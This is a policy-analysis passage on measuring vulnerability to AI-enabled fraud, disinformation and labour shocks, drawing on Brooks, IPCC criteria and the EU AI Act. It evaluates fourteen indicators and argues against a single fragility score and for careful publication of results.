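Time horizon also matters because, as Brooks points out, adaptation takes time, so adaptive capacity reduces vulnerability only to hazards that are slow or arrive later. A country that could train a thousand fraud investigators over the next five years still has only its existing defences against a scam call today.

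Brooks expresses this as a formula:

Vₜ = V₀ − αt

Here V₀ is vulnerability today, α is how much a society could reduce it each year, and Vₜ is the vulnerability it could reach after t years. In an invented example, one country starts at 60 and can cut its vulnerability by 5 points a year, while its neighbour starts at 50 and can cut it by 1. The neighbour is less vulnerable today, but if both improve at these rates, they are level after two and a half years, and after five years the first country is at 35 and the neighbour at 45.

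The developer releasing a model next month should therefore look at V₀, and the ministry should look at both V₀ and α. An index that adds V₀ and α would be wrong for both the developer and the ministry.

Societies rarely do everything they could, so the formula gives the best case. Brooks also notes that adaptive capacity changes over time and that the hazard itself can reduce it. A labour shock could do this by cutting the tax revenue meant to pay for retraining.

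### Conditions that matter for many hazards

Brooks distinguishes generic determinants of vulnerability, which make people more vulnerable to most hazards, from specific determinants, which do so only for particular hazards. His generic determinants include poverty, inequality, poor health and low social status. Living on a flood plain is a specific determinant, because it makes a family more vulnerable to floods but not to drought.

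The distinction also applies to AI-enabled harms, but the generic list has to be used more carefully because scammers choose their victims. Poverty, for example, makes almost any loss harder to survive but also makes people less attractive to investment scammers.

Generic conditions, such as savings, good health and access to a fair court, seem to matter mainly after the harm has begun, when they help people recover from either a theft or a layoff. Who is harmed depends more on specific conditions, such as whether a bank holds unusual payments or whether software can do a clerk's work. A government that wants to limit damage from hazards it cannot foresee should therefore measure the generic conditions, while a regulator that wants to prevent one known type of scam needs to measure the specific ones.

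### Which weaknesses are "key"

A serious weakness may do no damage if no hazard reaches it. The IPCC's *Emergent Risks and Key Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of the 2014 assessment, calls a vulnerability "key" only if it could combine with hazardous events or trends to produce severe harm. For example, a village with no protection against bank fraud faces little risk from it if nobody there has a bank account.

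The rule includes future exposure, so the village's weakness could become key when people there start paying by phone. AI can increase exposure quickly, for example when a model becomes fluent in a language that few scammers speak.

The IPCC judges whether a vulnerability is key by five criteria:

- whether people are or will be exposed
- how important the threatened community or system is
- how limited their ability to cope and adapt is
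- how persistent the weakness is, and whether the damage can be reversed
- whether they are susceptible to several pressures at once

A vulnerability doesn't have to meet all five criteria, though it usually meets more than one. American secretaries, for example, hold jobs exposed to AI, and they rank low in capacity to adapt. For a secretary with no savings in a town with one large employer, the weakness is also persistent. Several pressures could also hit her at once, since somebody who has just lost a job is a good target for a fake job offer.

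### Six tests for an indicator

An assessor who has found a key weakness still has to choose a measure of it. Before adopting an indicator, the assessor should ask six questions:

1. Is there a stated causal path from the condition to the harm?
2. Is it known whether a higher value means more or less vulnerability to this harm?
3. Has anyone compared the indicator with harm that was recorded later?
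4. Will the data arrive in time for the decision?
5. Are there figures for areas, groups or institutions below the national level?
6. Would it be hard to improve the score without reducing the harm?

Attendance at fraud-awareness courses does well on several of these criteria. The causal path is plausible, and a council can count its own attendees every month. But there is hardly any evidence that such courses prevent losses, and an employer could double attendance by requiring all staff to watch a video.

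The share of fraud losses that victims get back is a better indicator, provided the regulator counts all losses. If the regulator counts only claims that qualify for a refund, a bank can improve its score by ruling more claims ineligible. Such gaming is more likely when scores bring rewards or penalties, so an indicator that works well for researchers may stop working once a regulator sets targets for it.

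Assessors should not use an indicator without a causal path and a known direction, because they would not know how to interpret it. The evidence required should depend on the stakes. An untested indicator may be good enough for deciding where to advertise a free helpline, but not for deciding which districts lose their fraud investigators.

How often to update an indicator depends on how fast the condition it measures changes. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research recommends ideally updating indices of social vulnerability every year. Yearly updates are frequent enough for household savings, but not for the share of calls in which scammers use cloned voices, which could change greatly within a few months.

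### Fourteen indicators

The table applies these tests to fourteen indicators. "Raises" means a higher value probably worsens the harm, "lowers" means a higher value probably reduces it, and a dash means there is no clear link. A question mark means the direction is based on reasoning alone. An asterisk marks indicators whose direction differs between harms or depends on circumstances. The frequencies are typical of rich countries, and many other countries collect the data less often.

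| Indicator | What it stands for | Disinformation | Fraud | Labour shock | Source and frequency | Tested against harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults who use the internet* | How easily people can be reached online | Raises | Raises | Either | Household surveys, yearly | Only as market size for disinformation, with mixed results |
| National income per person* | Money to steal, exposed jobs and means to cope | – | Either | Either | National accounts, yearly | No |
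| Trust in news and officials* | Willingness to believe what they say | Either | Either? | – | Opinion surveys, yearly | Only against false stories that people reported seeing |
| Households that could pay three months' bills without wages* | Ability to survive a loss of income | – | Either? | Lowers | Household finance surveys, every few years | Savings helped people cope with earlier job losses |
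| People aged 65 or older* | Savings at risk and difficulty finding new work | – | Raises average loss | Either | Population statistics, yearly | Yes, for the size of fraud losses and for recovery from layoffs |
| Adults with somebody to ask* | Chance of a second opinion | Either? | Lowers | – | Needs a new survey | No |
| Social media as a source of news | Reach of unchecked stories | Raises | Raises? | – | News surveys, yearly | Only against reported exposure, experts' ratings and willingness to share |
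| Political control of the media | Lack of independent news | Raises | – | – | Experts' ratings, yearly | Only against reported exposure, in one study |
| Undecided voters | Openness to persuasion | Raises | – | – | Opinion polls, weekly before elections | Indirectly, in experiments on stated votes |
| Share of all scam losses returned | Recovery | – | Lowers | – | Banks' records, yearly | Measures part of the harm itself |
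| Scam money received per million of payments, by bank | Weak controls on accounts | – | Raises | – | Regulators' data, yearly | Measures scam payments directly |
| Unemployed people who receive benefits | Replacement of lost wages | – | – | Lowers | Benefit records, monthly | Yes, for coping with earlier job losses |
| Variety of local industries | Choice of other employers | – | – | Lowers | Business registers, yearly | Yes, against the China shock |
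| Hiring of under-25s in exposed jobs | Early sign of a shock | – | – | Lowers | Payroll records, monthly | Fell before any wider layoffs, but the cause is disputed |

Most of the asterisks reflect a conflict between exposure and capacity. Internet access lets scammers reach people, but it also helps unemployed people look for work. Trust has a different problem, because someone who trusts the police is more likely both to report a scam and to obey a caller who claims to be a police officer.

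The strongest indicators are mostly narrow. The broadest, such as income and trust, are easy to find in published data, which may be why so many indices include them, but it is least clear whether higher values of these mean more or less vulnerability.

### The case against a single fragility score

None of the fourteen indicators is known to be linked to all three harms in the same direction, and seven are clearly linked to only one harm. A single score would therefore average numbers that mostly measure different things.

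Choosing better weights would not solve this, because the right weight for an indicator can depend on how likely each hazard is. Suppose that higher household savings add $2 million a year to what scammers steal in a region, because there is more to take. In a year of mass layoffs, the same savings also prevent $5 million of hardship. They therefore reduce total harm by $3 million in that year, but increase it by $2 million in a year without layoffs. Savings should lower the region's fragility score only if layoffs are likely enough, so setting the weight requires a forecast of the hazards, which a contextual assessment was supposed to make unnecessary.

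Climate research gives some support for separate scores. PROVIA describes a study by Richard Tol and Gary Yohe, who tested whether 34 national characteristics could explain recorded damage from disasters. They found no statistically significant link for 24 of them, and the ones that mattered varied by hazard. The Potsdam institute cites research finding that vulnerability can be assessed more reliably with criteria specific to a hazard or sector than with general ones.

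A fragility score of 0.62 does not show a government how to divide its budget, although the need to divide one budget is the best argument for having a single score. A finance minister who has to split $100 million between fraud controls and unemployment insurance needs to compare how much harm each programme would prevent per dollar, and that requires an outcome assessment.

A short profile for each harm would be more useful, with perhaps four or five indicators for which it is known whether a higher value means more or less vulnerability to that harm. A government could add a separate list of general conditions that help people recover, as long as it does not average them with the harm-specific indicators.

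### Person, community, institution or country

What an indicator means can depend on the unit it describes, such as a household or a country. According to Brooks, a household's ability to adapt depends on things like its health, education, money and social networks, while a country's depends on its wealth, its regulations, the effectiveness of its institutions, and how well government, business and civil society work together. Total household savings, for example, do not show whether the central bank can stop a fraudulent transfer.

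The Potsdam institute warns that an indicator suited to one scale usually cannot be used at another. Average income is a reasonable first guide to whether a state can afford unemployment insurance, but a poor guide to whether a particular clerk has any savings.

The most useful unit to measure is usually the one the decision-maker can act on. For the regulator, this is the bank. If the regulator measured only customers, it might find that victims at one bank are older and conclude that age is the problem, when the bank is letting suspicious payments through. For the ministry, the unit is the household or the occupation, since the ministry can pay benefits to people and fund training for jobs. A community is the right unit when people share local employers or get their news from the same few sources.

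Language groups would probably be a better starting point than countries for a developer deciding where to launch a voice-cloning feature, although most national statistics do not use them as a unit. A model that becomes fluent in Russian can reach Russian speakers in Moldova as well as in Russia, and a national average for Moldova would hide how exposed they are.

The choice of unit also affects who gets the blame. Brooks worries that researchers and officials focus on the characteristics of poor people to avoid challenging powerful interests. His example is investment in export farming, which cannot keep people in the countryside if trade barriers and foreign subsidies make their crops worthless. An assessment of fraud that measures only pensioners' knowledge will tend to recommend teaching pensioners, even if most of the money passes through a few badly run banks. Assessors can reduce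 this bias by measuring at least one unit above the people who suffer the harm.

### The AI Act's vulnerable groups

Lawmakers often define vulnerability by listing groups. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply: someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system; the system exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities; it aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect; and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

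The list includes some people who clearly need protection. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of an AI-powered toy for children. In its guidance on a related ban, the European Commission notes that harm that is minor for most people may be significant for children, older people or people with disabilities. This is close to the idea of sensitivity.

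A list of groups is a poor way to find likely victims of fraud. A lonely 45-year-old with a good salary and no disability is an attractive target for a romance scam but does not clearly belong to any listed group. A healthy 70-year-old does belong to one because of her age, though she may be at little risk if she asks her daughter about every strange message.

The list also covers only people, so it misses weak institutions, such as a newsroom that has no time to check a new contributor. The ban concerns distorted behaviour, so it leaves out labour shocks, since an employer can replace a clerk with software without anyone manipulating her.

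These gaps are less serious in a law than they would be in an index. The Act separately bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, whoever the victim is. The Commission also cites a 2024 judgment from the EU's highest court, which found that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions. A court needs broad categories that it can apply to a case after the fact, but an assessor needs to know beforehand whom to help. The assessor could use the Act's groups as a first filter and then look for combinations of conditions, such as being over 75, living alone and having nobody to ask.

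### The costs of publishing

Publishing a list of the most vulnerable places can harm the people who live there, for example through stigma. If a council labels a district "highly vulnerable to fraud", banks might treat its residents' ordinary payments as suspicious, and residents may resent the label even if it brings them help. According to PROVIA, it is often essential to involve the people concerned in capacity analysis, partly because this gives them a sense of ownership. Residents who helped to choose the indicators may find the results easier to accept, and they can point out mistakes before the results are published.

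Political disputes over indicators are hard to avoid. The IPCC accepts that calling a vulnerability "key" involves a value judgement, because societies rank possible losses differently. One government may care most about stolen savings and another about public order. Some indicators also reflect badly on the people in power. A government that controls the news has an incentive to reject a bad score for political control of the media, and could refuse to supply data for the next edition. Independent researchers should therefore collect the data for such indicators from sources that the government cannot withdraw.

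For fraud, the main drawback of publishing results is that scammers can read them too. In a hypothetical city with ten equal districts and 100,000 scam calls a year, 3% of calls succeed in the weakest district and 1% in the others. The table shows how many victims there would be if the council published a map of the results, and how far helping the weakest district would change that number.

| | Calls spread evenly | All calls go to the weakest district |
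| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra help | 1,200 victims | 3,000 victims |
| Help halves the success rate there | 1,050 victims | 1,500 victims |

If the map attracts every scammer, the city has more victims than before, even though the help works. Not all scammers would follow a map, and many already know where their calls succeed. But if the council sent the same help without publishing the map, the city would have only 1,050 victims.

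Keeping an index secret also has drawbacks, because outsiders cannot check it and a developer could claim that its private assessment found no problem. The decision to publish should depend on who can use the information. For example, if a bank receives far more scam money than its rivals, publishing its name would put pressure on it to improve its controls. Scammers would learn little from it, since they have probably already found the weak controls by trying to open accounts. The regulator could warn the bank a few months before publishing, as security researchers often warn software makers before disclosing a flaw.

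Isolated pensioners on a particular street, by contrast, cannot quickly change their circumstances, and a scammer could use their location the same day. Local officials should have the street-level figures, and independent researchers should be able to check them under confidentiality rules, but the public needs only totals for areas large enough that nobody can use them to find targets.
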